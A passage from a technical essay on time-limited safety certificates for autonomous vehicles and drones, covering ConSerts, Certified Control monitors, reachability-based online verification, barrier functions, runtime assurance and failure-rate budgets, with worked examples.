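The symbol $\land$ means "and". $C$ is true if radio messages take less than 300 milliseconds, and $F$ is true if the follower's own speed measurement is healthy. $L_2$ and $L_4$ are the leader's guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h and 4 km/h too high, respectively. They depend on the leader's wheel-speed sensors ($W$) and on a separate estimate ($E$) that the leader computes from engine speed.

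If the wheel-speed sensors fail, $W$ becomes false and the leader withdraws $L_2$. $L_4$ remains valid because it needs only the engine-based estimate. The follower can no longer claim close platooning, but its conditions for wide platooning still hold, so it drops back a little and the platoon continues.

| What fails | What the leader guarantees | What the follower guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Speed at most 2 km/h too high | Close platooning |
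| Wheel-speed sensors | Speed at most 4 km/h too high | Wide platooning |
| Engine-based estimate | Nothing | No platooning |
| Radio (delay of 300 ms or more) | Speed at most 2 km/h too high | No platooning |

In the third row, the platoon breaks up even though the wheel-speed sensors still work, because this tree contains no argument that those sensors are good enough alone. A ConSert can permit only what somebody has already justified. If engineers had evidence that the sensors were good enough, they could add an "or" to the tree.

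The tree also leaves out the transition from one level to the next. When the wheel-speed sensors fail, the gap is suddenly about 1.2 metres too short. If the follower can reliably brake at 5 metres per second squared, slowing by roughly 1 km/h corrects this, because a slower truck needs less room to stop. Gentle braking would take about half a second, on top of the time to detect the fault and send the message. Until then, the trucks are too close for either guarantee to hold, unless engineers built in some reserve.

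The follower is ultimately responsible for safety because it is the only truck that can end the platoon safely when the radio link is down. But it cannot inspect the leader's sensors, so if the leader fails to detect a fault in its wheel-speed sensors, the follower will rely on a false guarantee and drive too close.

Reich and colleagues present a design exercise based on an industrial case, without driving tests. Schneider found in a thesis that the approach is feasible and identified limitations. Practical guidance still lags behind the research. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* introduces an open handbook for practitioners and describes ConSerts as accessible until now mainly through scientific publications.

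### Safety models that machines can read

A ConSert keeps only the final logic of a safety argument. The hazard analyses, failure models and test results behind it stay in the engineers' documents, which another company's tools may not be able to read. Schneider and colleagues therefore proposed the digital dependability identity, a machine-readable model that holds the requirements for a component or system, the argument that it meets them, and the evidence. Dependability here includes safety, security and reliability. Engineers would create the model during design, issue it when the product is released, and maintain it throughout the product's life.

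The proposal needs a common format, tools for combining models from many suppliers, and a way to evaluate those models in the field. Manufacturers could consult a central registry to check whether a new product can work safely with those already in use. Machines that meet unexpectedly would evaluate each other's models on board. Schneider and colleagues called ConSerts an "embryonic" version of this and left open how to handle uncertain or incomplete observations during operation.

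The main benefit for an expiring certificate is that its claims are linked to evidence. If a test result turns out to be wrong, software could trace which guarantees depend on it. The version on board a truck would be much smaller than the engineers'. According to Reich and colleagues, it needs only the guarantees, the demands, the logic that connects them and the conditions to monitor.

*DEIS* (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues, 2017) describes several steps by which safety engineering could move further into operation. ConSerts deal with "known unknowns", conditions that engineers foresaw but could not settle in advance. A more capable system would run tests during operation to obtain missing evidence, and a still more capable one would change the tests or their pass criteria. The most capable would reassess its own hazards and safety goals, which the paper described as "hardly conceivable"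 at the time. The European project it describes planned four trials of digital dependability identities: monitoring drivers' health, simulating automated driving, connecting train and trackside equipment, and supporting cancer doctors' decisions through an app.

*A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) applied a related idea to an abstract platoon. It combined safety analysis from the design stage with evidence from operation, so that software could recommend ways to stay close to safe states.

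### Demonstrations on drones

The more practical tests have used drones. In *SafeDrones*, Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022) built an early version of an *executable* identity, one that runs during operation, and put it on a commercial four-rotor drone that inspects power lines. It starts from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into combinations of possible causes. Measurements of battery level and processor temperature update the tree's probabilities every second, whereas those in an ordinary fault tree are fixed.

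For the processor, the calculation uses a standard formula for the effect of heat on electronics:

$$\text{expected life} = \frac{\text{life at } T_r}{\exp\left[\dfrac{E_a}{k}\left(\dfrac{1}{T_r} - \dfrac{1}{T_a}\right)\right]}$$

$T_r$ is a reference temperature and $T_a$ the actual one, both in kelvin. The energy $E_a$ describes how sensitive the part is to heat, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. With the team's values (1,000 hours at 29°C and an $E_a$ of 0.3 electronvolts), a processor at 60°C would have an expected life of about 340 hours.

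The software recommends an emergency landing when the drone's estimated probability of failure exceeds 0.9. In the fault-free scenario, the estimate stayed below that threshold and the drone finished its inspection. This threshold is useful for showing that the mechanism works, but no relying party would accept a certificate that stayed valid at an 85% chance of failure. Aslansefat and colleagues say the threshold should depend on the mission and on how long a safe landing takes. The battery model has only four levels, so the estimated risk jumps when the charge falls below 75%, even though the battery has barely changed.

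They suggested that such estimates could feed into ConSerts, and a later European project did this for teams of search-and-rescue drones. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, give each drone a ConSert that combines its reliability (high, medium or low) with the accuracy of its navigation. The best navigation level guarantees an error below 0.5 metres, and weaker levels guarantee 0.75 metres or 1 metre. Depending on the result, the drone continues, holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing. A drone in good condition can also take over tasks from others, and a ConSert for the whole mission determines whether to redistribute the work.

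Some of the evidence concerns attacks and unfamiliar conditions. The satellite-navigation guarantee depends partly on software that checks for signs of an attack. Another program compares recent camera images with the images used to train the drone's person detector, and confidence in the detector falls as the difference grows.

The team tested the system in the field and in simulation, and reports that the drones were available 91% of the time and that the search-and-rescue algorithm was 99.8% accurate. When the system detected faked satellite signals, nearby drones helped the affected drone land safely without satellite navigation. These results are good evidence that a network of ConSerts can run on real drones and choose useful responses. But neither percentage measures how often a guarantee was false while in force, which is what a relying party most needs to know.

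### Evidence attached to every action

A ConSert takes each piece of runtime evidence as a yes or no. For a self-driving car, getting that answer right is often the hard part. An answer such as "no obstacle ahead" may come from a large neural network that nobody can verify. Daniel Jackson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with the Toyota Research Institute, designed an architecture called Certified Control to avoid having to trust that network.

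In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues want a safety monitor to be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *honest* (intervening only when the proposed action is unsafe) and *sound* (preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions). Simplicity matters because proofs take a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years.

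They argue that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties. For example, a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes only when a tenth of the reflections are close could miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If engineers made it more sensitive, it would brake for snow. A monitor that could tell snow from a motorcycle would need complex software of its own and would be very hard to verify.

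In Certified Control, the main controller assembles a certificate for each action it proposes, containing the action, a selection of signed sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. A small separate monitor checks the certificate before the action runs, and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence is inadequate. The design leaves the difficult work to the controller because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, the controller can use any method to identify and remove reflections from snow, because the monitor checks only the points that remain.

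Those points are physical evidence. A laser reflection from 50 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way there. To approve driving straight ahead, the monitor checks that the points

- carry valid signatures from the sensor;
- all lie beyond the car's stopping distance;
- cover the full width and height of the lane;
- include every lidar scan row that falls within the lane, with no horizontal gap above a set limit.

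Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains why a faulty or malicious controller would struggle to hide a mailbox in the road. The certificate would fail if the controller included points on the mailbox, because they are too close, or if it omitted them, because that leaves a gap. Omitting all the points on that side of the lane would leave the lane only partly covered, and invented points would lack a valid signature.

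### The lidar experiments

The team tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car with a real lidar, dropping paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor correctly accepted the remaining points. The team then made the controller filter too aggressively, so that it also discarded reflections from thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor detected the gap and rejected the certificate. It decided correctly both times, but two tests are far too few to give an error rate.

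The controller also used an algorithm to cut the data it sent from more than 25,000 points for a full scan to about 70, without changing the monitor's decision. When Richmond timed both programs on a laptop with one saved scan, this raised the controller's time from 7.0 to 9.6 milliseconds and reduced the monitor's from 3.3 to 0.6. Chow and colleagues report a longer time for the check, tens of milliseconds. The lidar produces a scan every 50 milliseconds, so Richmond's version could easily check every one.

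The monitor has 82 lines of code and the controller has 2,231, about 27 times as many, though 2,064 of the controller's lines come from general-purpose software libraries. A controller for a real car would be far larger, while the monitor might hardly need to grow.

With one setting, an accepted certificate ruled out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, which is the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. The laser beams spread out, so the smallest detectable width grows in proportion to distance and would be about 47 centimetres at 50 metres. At motorway speed, this setting could rule out a car in the lane ahead but not a motorcycle, so a truthful certificate would have to include the obstacle size instead of stating only that the road is clear. A stricter setting would need more points and more checking time.

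The group also tried camera images, which are weaker evidence because a pixel does not show that anything is physically there. The monitor checked whether proposed lane markings were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. It caught several errors in openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system, but each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow for a production car. It also rejected correct proposals when markings were faded or hidden. In another test, the group raised one of two tape "lane lines" above the floor to imitate a bright reflection on a concrete barrier. The pair looked plausible from the camera's position, but lidar points showed that one line was not on the ground, and the monitor rejected it.

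### What the monitor cannot see

Richmond calls the first limitation the blindness of lidar. The monitor can detect the size and shape of an obstacle but can't identify what it is. A paper bag can leave the same hole in the data as a falling rock, and a shower of small stones can look like snow. The lidar on the model car also had only 16 scan rows, so it could miss a thin horizontal object, such as a parking barrier, that lay between two rows.

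The monitor also cannot track change over time, because its designers kept it simple by having it store nothing from earlier certificates. It therefore cannot distinguish an object that is falling fast from one that is fluttering, or a distant vehicle that is approaching from one that is driving away. Richmond suggests that the controller could supply evidence from several scans when an action depends on movement. Chow and colleagues would like evidence to accumulate over successive certificates, for example when passing traffic briefly hides a lane marking.

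Some parts are still trusted without a check, including the sensors, the actuators that move the car, and the low-level software that drives the actuators. A signature proves that a reading came from the lidar, but not that the reading is correct, because a reflective road surface could still mislead the lidar. The tests also covered only decisions to continue ahead. The approach needs a controller whose reasoning can be laid out as checkable evidence, which a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands may be unable to provide.

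### When does the permission end?

A ConSert determines which level of operation a group of machines may use, given their present condition, while Certified Control determines whether one machine may take its next action.

| | ConSerts | Certified Control |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues | Experts approve the tree; the running system derives the current guarantee | The main controller, for each proposed action |
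| Who checks | Experts check the argument in advance; partner machines match guarantees to demands | A small separate monitor in the same vehicle |
| What must be trusted | The argument, the runtime evidence and the partners' reports | The argument behind the check, the monitor, sensors, low-level control and actuators |
| How long it lasts | Until a condition in the tree changes | For one proposed action |
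| What triggers re-evaluation | A change in evidence or guarantees, or a new combination of machines | A new proposed action |

Certified Control comes closer to a certificate that someone other than its author can check, because its monitor receives the sensor readings themselves, while the follower in the platoon receives only the leader's conclusion. The designs could be combined. For example, the leader could send signed wheel-speed readings with its guarantee, and a small monitor in the follower could check them.

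Neither design has an explicit expiry time. Richmond's scheme for signing lidar points comes closest, with a timestamp. The monitor compares the timestamp with its own clock and rejects old data, which stops an attacker from replaying an earlier scan of an empty road. This limits how old the evidence may be when the monitor checks it, but not how long the result may be relied on afterwards. The age limit would need to be tight, because a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 16 metres in half a second, although Richmond notes that a driver's surroundings generally do not change very quickly. So far the scheme has run only in simulation. Two of the four signature methods she tried were fast enough, and the better protected of these, a public-key method called Ed25519, took 18 milliseconds to sign and verify 100 points.

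To give a ConSert an expiry time, engineers would have to replace each plain "yes" with "yes, until time $T$". The logic of the tree then gives the expiry of the whole guarantee:

$$T(A \land B) = \min\big(T(A),\, T(B)\big) \qquad\qquad T(A \lor B) = \max\big(T(A),\, T(B)\big)$$

A guarantee that needs both conditions expires when the first one does. If either condition is enough, the guarantee lasts until the later one expires. Suppose the platoon's radio condition is valid for 2 seconds, the follower's speed measurement for 3, the wheel-speed sensors for 1 and the engine-based estimate for 4. Close platooning would then expire after 1 second and wide platooning after 2. The tree would produce a timetable for narrowing the certificate, so the follower could start slowing half a second before the first deadline instead of reacting after it. The follower would also need enough time to leave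 the platoon before the second deadline. The trucks would need synchronised clocks or a safe allowance for the delay in each message.

In Certified Control, the monitor could calculate an expiry from distance and speed. If the points show a clear lane for 120 metres and the car needs 96 metres to stop from 70 miles per hour (31.3 metres per second), a stationary obstacle just beyond the clear stretch would come within stopping distance after (120 − 96) / 31.3 = 0.77 seconds. The monitor could tolerate about 15 missed scans before it had to intervene. An expiry would also let the monitor respond when the controller crashes and sends nothing. The monitor would need a reliable clock and a safe action ready, and sudden braking may not be safe on a motorway.

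The calculation fails for an oncoming car, which keeps approaching while the first car brakes, and for a pedestrian who steps in from the side. The platoon's timetable also cannot account for a sudden sensor failure. In both designs, expiry is easy to calculate, but evidence for each time limit is hard to find.

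## Proofs of safety that hold for a limited time

The laws of motion can determine how long a proof of safety holds for a moving machine. As in the Certified Control example, a car's permission to continue can expire at the last moment when it could still brake to a stop within the clear stretch of road.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

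$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 20 \times 0.1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 27 \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\rho$ its reaction time and $b$ its braking. If 60 metres of road will stay clear, the car has 33 metres to spare and covers them in 1.65 seconds. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 52 metres to stop. That leaves 8 metres, or 0.4 seconds. Halving the grip has removed about three quarters of the permission.

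For a clear distance $d$, the time before the car must brake is

$$T = \frac{d}{v} - \rho - \frac{v}{2b}$$

Here $d/v$ is how long the car would take to reach the end of the clear road at its current speed, and the other two terms reserve time for reacting and braking. Processing the sensor data uses part of $T$. If it takes 0.18 seconds, 1.47 seconds remain on the dry road and 0.22 seconds on the wet one.

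The calculation assumes that the road will *stay* clear, which depends on where everyone nearby could go.

### Every state the system could enter

A reachable set contains every state that a system could enter within a given horizon, such as the next three seconds. A car's state includes its position and speed. Software usually calculates the set separately for each moment up to the horizon. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, define the set at time $r$ essentially as

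$$\mathcal{R}(r) = \big\{\, \chi(r, x_0, u) \;\big|\; x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\; u(t) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } t \in [0, r] \,\big\}$$

The set $\mathcal{X}_0$ contains every starting state consistent with the measurements, allowing for measurement error. The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every control input the system could apply, such as braking or steering. The function $\chi$ gives the state that results from starting at $x_0$ and applying the series of inputs $u$.

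If a car travelling at 10 metres per second can speed up or brake at 5 metres per second squared, it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further on after one second, and between 10 and 30 metres after two. The range of possible positions has grown from 5 metres to 20. This growth is the main reason such proofs cover only short periods.

To test a plan, the software converts reachable sets into areas of road, taking account of each vehicle's size. The plan passes if

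$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{car}}(t) \cap \mathcal{O}_{\text{others}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, h]$$

In words, at every moment up to the horizon $h$, the area the automated car could occupy does not overlap the area anyone else could occupy. The car's area allows for small departures from its plan, caused for example by sensor noise or imperfect steering. An overlap means only that the software cannot rule out a collision.

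Exact reachable sets often take too long to compute, so software calculates larger sets that are certain to contain them. Checking a plan against these larger sets may rule out a safe plan but cannot let an unsafe one through. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes such sets quickly enough to use while driving, without the extensive preparation that a comparable method needs. The method cut safety violations by over 99% in a racing simulation and drove a model racecar without crashes. For a certificate, any remaining violations would matter more than the percentage, because the issuer would have to know whether a stated assumption had failed or the method itself had a gap.

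### What other people may do

The result also depends on which behaviour the software allows for from other road users. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) compares several choices. If the software allows for everything physically possible, an oncoming car might swerve across at any moment, so the automated car could never prove it safe to pass one on a two-lane road. A proof that covers only the most likely behaviour fails as soon as somebody does something unusual.

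Koschi's software considers every movement by other drivers that is physically possible and legal. It allows for hard braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not for reversing, leaving the road, moving into a lane for oncoming traffic or exceeding the speed limit by more than a chosen factor. The software starts from all physically possible movements and removes only the illegal ones, so if engineers forget to include a traffic rule, the car becomes more cautious rather than less safe.

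Koschi calls the resulting property "legal safety". It means the car will not collide with anyone who obeys the rules. This is weaker than never being in a collision, since another driver can always run into the back of the car. Another standard, passive safety, requires only that the car be stationary when a collision occurs. That may suit a slow robot, but on a motorway it would let a car stop where the lorry behind could not avoid it. A certificate should name the standard it uses, because an insurer may care who caused a crash, while a passenger mainly wants to avoid being in one.

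### No new plan without a way out

Rushby's case for checking safety during operation is especially strong in traffic. Pek and colleagues estimate that ten other vehicles on five lanes, with only 20 possible values for each variable, produce about $10^{82}$ situations. Online verification checks only the situation the car is in. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014).

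In later versions, a safety layer sits between the software that plans the car's route through traffic and the controller that carries out the plan. A typical plan covers several seconds, by which time the other vehicles' reachable sets may fill the road. The safety layer therefore verifies only a short opening part of the plan, followed by a *fail-safe manoeuvre* that brings the car to a stop somewhere safe, and not, for example, in the middle of a junction. Each cycle runs as follows:

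1. The software predicts everywhere that other road users could legally be.
2. It looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that branches off the proposed plan.
3. It checks that the opening part and the manoeuvre avoid all those places until the car has stopped.
4. If the check succeeds before the new plan is due to start, the car adopts the plan. If the check fails or comes late, the car continues with the last verified plan and, unless a later check succeeds in time, carries out its fail-safe manoeuvre.

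The proof is by induction. The car starts parked in a safe place. Every plan it adopts includes a verified way to stop, which remains safe because the prediction already allowed for everything others might legally do. The car therefore has a safe option whether the next check succeeds or fails.

This is almost a complete expiring certificate. The opening part is the validity period, the fail-safe manoeuvre is the fallback, and the next successful check is the renewal. The car verifies its fallback in advance, so it doesn't have to calculate a new one when a renewal fails. Pek and colleagues propose storing the manoeuvre in a separate, redundant memory so that the car can still carry it out if the safety layer's computer fails, provided the brakes, steering and controller still work.

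### How long the opening part can last

The *time-to-react* is the latest moment at which the car can leave its plan and still avoid a collision. Koschi's thesis includes two ways to estimate it. One uses reachable sets to find a time after which no escape exists. The other searches for escape manoeuvres and records the latest one it finds.

| Scene | Latest escape found | No escape from |
|---|---|---|
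| Stationary obstacle on a two-lane road, car at 20 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Left turn at a junction, car at 7 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.1 s |
| T-junction with three other road users, car at 14 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |

A certificate must use the shorter time, because a manoeuvre is known to work from that point. At the T-junction, the search also tested leaving the plan at 0.4 seconds, but the manoeuvre needed an acceleration of 10.9 metres per second squared, above the assumed limit of 10.

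These calculations looked three seconds ahead and did not require the car to end in a state that would remain safe afterwards. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* adds that requirement and also lets the car swerve into a neighbouring lane if braking alone is not enough. With their settings, a car at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) needs about 28 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle but only 17 to swerve around it. At that speed, the option to swerve extends the permission by 0.8 seconds, provided the other lane is free.

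### Tests on a car and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side while a foam dummy car stood in the lane. The safety layer let the car continue for 7 seconds, then stopped it just in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided collisions in all 127 experiments, and verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three described in detail. The experiments are a good test of whether a real car can follow the manoeuvres, but a weaker test of the predictions, because the researchers used dummies and simulated road users whose behaviour they had chosen.

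To see how often the safety layer would interrupt ordinary driving, the researchers recorded four trips on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards, treating the human driver's actions as the plan. They reported results for the trip with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed.

| Why the check failed | Number | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
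| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Software did not know who had right of way | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver failed to find a manoeuvre that existed | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another car drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Unjustified |

The 1.64% failure rate amounts to 101 failures in an average trip of 23 minutes, or more than four a minute if they were evenly spread. They were probably clustered, because a single situation can cause several failures in a row, as happened when the car left the map. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The study is good evidence that the car could renew its permission most of the time, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the checks never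 controlled the car.

Koschi's thesis also reprints a 2020 paper, written with Pek, Manzinger and Althoff, that applied the method to recorded city traffic. Its safety layer checked a new plan every 0.6 seconds, and each check took 0.177 seconds on average. One of the planners ignored all other road users, and at a left turn the safety layer made its car brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and wait for less than 2 seconds before completing the turn safely. However, the recorded drivers cannot respond to anything the automated car does differently, such as braking hard in front of them.

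The planner's quality affects comfort and speed, but the proof does not depend on it, so the method is attractive for planners that nobody can verify. *SanDRA* (2025), for instance, uses reachable sets and fail-safe manoeuvres to check a large language model's driving decisions. Like the earlier guarantees, its guarantee covers only road users whose behaviour fits the assumed rules and models.

### Claims without an end date

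The braking calculation gives an expiry time because it assumes that the car keeps its speed until the deadline. If a reliable controller always brakes when necessary, the car will never hit a stationary wall, and the safety claim needs no expiry time.

Proving this requires a careful definition of a safe state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can save it. They therefore count a set of states $C_S$ as safe only if it contains no violations and is *invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside:

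$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \geq t_0$$

Invariance depends on the controller as well as the machine. A car has a far smaller safe set if its driver never brakes than if the driver brakes when needed.

Barrier functions are one way to keep a system inside such a set. They give each state a number that is zero at the edge of the set and positive inside it. For the car and the wall, ignoring reaction time, a suitable function is

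$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

which is the distance that would be left over if the car braked now. A *control barrier function* also limits what the controller may do, by requiring

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a constant that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. For the car, this works out as a limit on its acceleration $a$:

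$$a \leq b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha$ equal to 1 per second and maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car doing 20 metres per second at 60 metres from the wall may accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared. At the same speed, it may no longer accelerate at 45 metres, must brake at 4 or more at 35 metres, and needs full braking at 25 metres. The intervention is therefore gradual, whereas a car that waited for its deadline would go from no braking to full braking at once.

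A proof that a system will stay safe indefinitely holds only while its model is accurate. If rain halves the grip, a car that calculates $h = 0$ at 25 metres, meaning it has just enough room to stop, actually needs 50 metres. The certificate therefore still needs an expiry time, based on how long the issuer can vouch for its assumptions about the tyres, road and sensors. Estimating the chance that these assumptions still hold takes statistics as well as proof.

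Another method works backwards from collisions to find the states from which the car can no longer be sure of avoiding one. *DualShield* (2026) does this for an automated car near human drivers, assuming they make the worst possible moves. Software can do most of the heavy computation in advance and look up the answer while the car is driving. The calculation covers a chosen period, so its result supports a safety claim only for that period.

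For complicated machines, engineers sometimes train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. The network may not meet the mathematical condition everywhere, so a barrier function is useful evidence only after someone has proved that it does. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a learned barrier function that overrode the controller whenever an action looked unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. The paper's own method formally verified the controlled system and certified that it would always remain safe.

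### Switching to a backup controller

Runtime assurance applies these ideas to a machine whose main controller is too complex to verify. A monitor checks the machine's state and the main controller's commands. When a command would endanger the machine, the monitor either switches to a simpler backup controller or changes the command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues call the version that switches controllers the Simplex architecture. Engineers can update the main controller without repeating the safety proof, although Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in that controller.

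The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pattern worked in service here, but one rescue does not show how often the system would fail.

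If engineers cannot describe the whole safe set in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the present state and check that it would reach a smaller set already known to be safe. As with the car's fail-safe manoeuvre, the machine may continue as long as the simulated recovery succeeds.

The simulation must predict far enough ahead. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested this with a physical vehicle that had to stay close to a set path. The team had chosen a prediction horizon of 10 steps in simulation, but on the real vehicle one combination of controllers broke the safety limit on two of the three curves tested. The violations occurred when the system switched to a different controller while the backup was still active. With a horizon of 15 steps, every combination stayed within the limit.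 For a later drive on an urban test track, the team chose 12 steps. An issuer would want separate evidence for that choice, because it is shorter than the horizon that had worked in every case.

### What the proof leaves out

A valid calculation can still lead to a crash if the friction estimate is wrong. Suppose the car in the opening example assumes a dry road when the road is wet. It continues for 1.65 seconds, then brakes with 27 metres left when it needs 52 to stop. If there is a wall at the end of the clear stretch, the car hits it at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. A cautious issuer would assume the lowest grip plausible for the conditions, because a car has little direct evidence of its grip until it brakes or corners hard.

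Hidden objects are easier to handle than missed ones because a car can detect that something, such as a parked van, is blocking its view. Koschi's software then allows for a "phantom" pedestrian or vehicle there and calculates its reachable set, meaning everywhere it could go. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a method that also plans for hidden road users and always keeps a safe fallback. The method's guarantee assumes that the car starts with a safe plan and that the reachable sets are either exact or too large.

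Neither approach helps if the camera has a clear view of a pedestrian but the software fails to recognise her. The software computes no reachable set for her, so the proof succeeds without accounting for her. Pek and Althoff explicitly assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Modern vehicles often use neural networks for detection, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) concluded that formal proofs of safety could not yet be expected for such complex systems. Online verification removes the need to trust the planner, but it still relies on the car's perception. Attaching signed sensor readings to each action, as in Certified Control, could partly address this problem.

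People also break traffic rules. When Koschi's safety layer detects a violation, such as an illegal lane change, it drops the broken rule from its predictions for that road user. The old guarantee ends at that point, and the software searches for a new fail-safe manoeuvre, which may not exist.

In one recorded scene, a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then into the road. The researchers had widened the prediction of where he might go because he seemed inattentive, so the car already had a manoeuvre that kept it behind him. A car on the road would have to detect signs of inattention itself, or else plan for the possibility that any pedestrian might step out.

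Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision happens, the proof shows that another road user broke a rule. That follows only if everything else the proof relied on was correct. If the automated car misjudged friction or missed a pedestrian, it could cause a crash even though everyone around it obeyed the law. Investigators would therefore need the sensor data and the assumptions as well as the proof.

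### Caution shortens the permission

Allowing for more possibilities makes the claim more reliable but also makes it expire sooner. In the opening example, if a van parked 40 metres ahead could hide a pedestrian who might step out at any moment, the car can count on only 40 metres of clear road.

| What the car allows for | Clear road | Stopping distance | Time before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 60 m | 27 m | 1.65 s |
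| Dry road, hidden pedestrian | 40 m | 27 m | 0.65 s |
| Wet road | 60 m | 52 m | 0.40 s |
| Wet road, hidden pedestrian | 40 m | 52 m | None |

In the last row, the car is already going too fast to prove that it can stop. With a new check every 0.6 seconds, as in Koschi's recorded scenes, the permission would run out between checks on the wet road without the van. On the dry road with the hidden pedestrian, it would last only 0.05 seconds longer than the interval between checks. A car that allowed for every possibility might therefore brake repeatedly for dangers that never appeared, which would annoy its passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

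Better information can recover some of the lost time without weakening the claim. In the Munich recordings, 33 of the 54 unjustified interventions happened because the software lacked the right-of-way rules. Adding those rules would shrink the other vehicles' reachable sets, so more checks would succeed. But the proof would also depend on other drivers giving way, which they don't always do. Engineers could reasonably include a rule where violations are rare and leave it out near a school, where a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

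The car can also slow down, which limits its certificate to a lower speed. On the wet road with the hidden pedestrian, slowing from 20 to 14 metres per second would cut its stopping distance to about 26 metres. The car could then continue for one second before it had to brake, without changing its assumptions about the road or the pedestrian.

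## Statistical estimates of how long operation will stay safe

A thruster can fail without warning, so the issuer of the inspection robot's certificate also has to work from the chance of failure. Suppose the operator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on each mission. This is the risk budget. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one within time $t$ is

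$$1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

The approximation is good while the result is small. A budget $B$ therefore lasts for

$$t = \frac{B}{\lambda}$$

At 0.0001 dangerous failures per hour, the certificate can last 60 minutes. If a vibration warning from a thruster raises the rate to 0.001 per hour, the certificate can last 6 minutes.

Those 6 minutes must include the trip to safety, so a robot that needs 5 minutes to surface can work for only 1 minute. Time already spent under water also counts, because the budget covers the whole mission. If the warning comes at 10:20, the robot has used a third of its budget, and the rest lasts 4 minutes at the new rate. The 5-minute ascent would slightly exceed the budget even if the robot started it at once. The issuer could avoid this by including the chance of such a warning, and the riskier ascent after it, in the original calculation.

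Only dangerous failures count toward the estimate. If a thruster fails once in 1,000 hours and one failure in ten pushes the robot into the platform leg, the dangerous failure rate is 0.0001 per hour. Working further from the leg would lower that rate and make the certificate valid for longer.

### Predicting when a part will wear out

Software estimates a part's remaining useful life from measurements such as vibration, temperature and power draw, using a physical model of wear or records of similar parts that ran until they broke. The heat formula in the SafeDrones experiment gave a processor at 60°C an expected life of about 340 hours, or about 0.003 failures per hour if the failure rate is constant. If every processor failure were dangerous, the chance of a dangerous failure would reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 after about 2 minutes.

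For a part that wears out, the issuer also needs to know how widely failure times vary. Suppose the software predicts that a thruster bearing has 50 hours left on average. The table uses the Weibull distribution, a standard model of failure times, with three spreads.

| Standard deviation of the failure time | Chance of failure in the next hour |
|---|---|
| 50 hours (constant rate) | 1 in 50 |
| 26 hours | 1 in 3,200 |
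| 18 hours | 1 in 175,000 |

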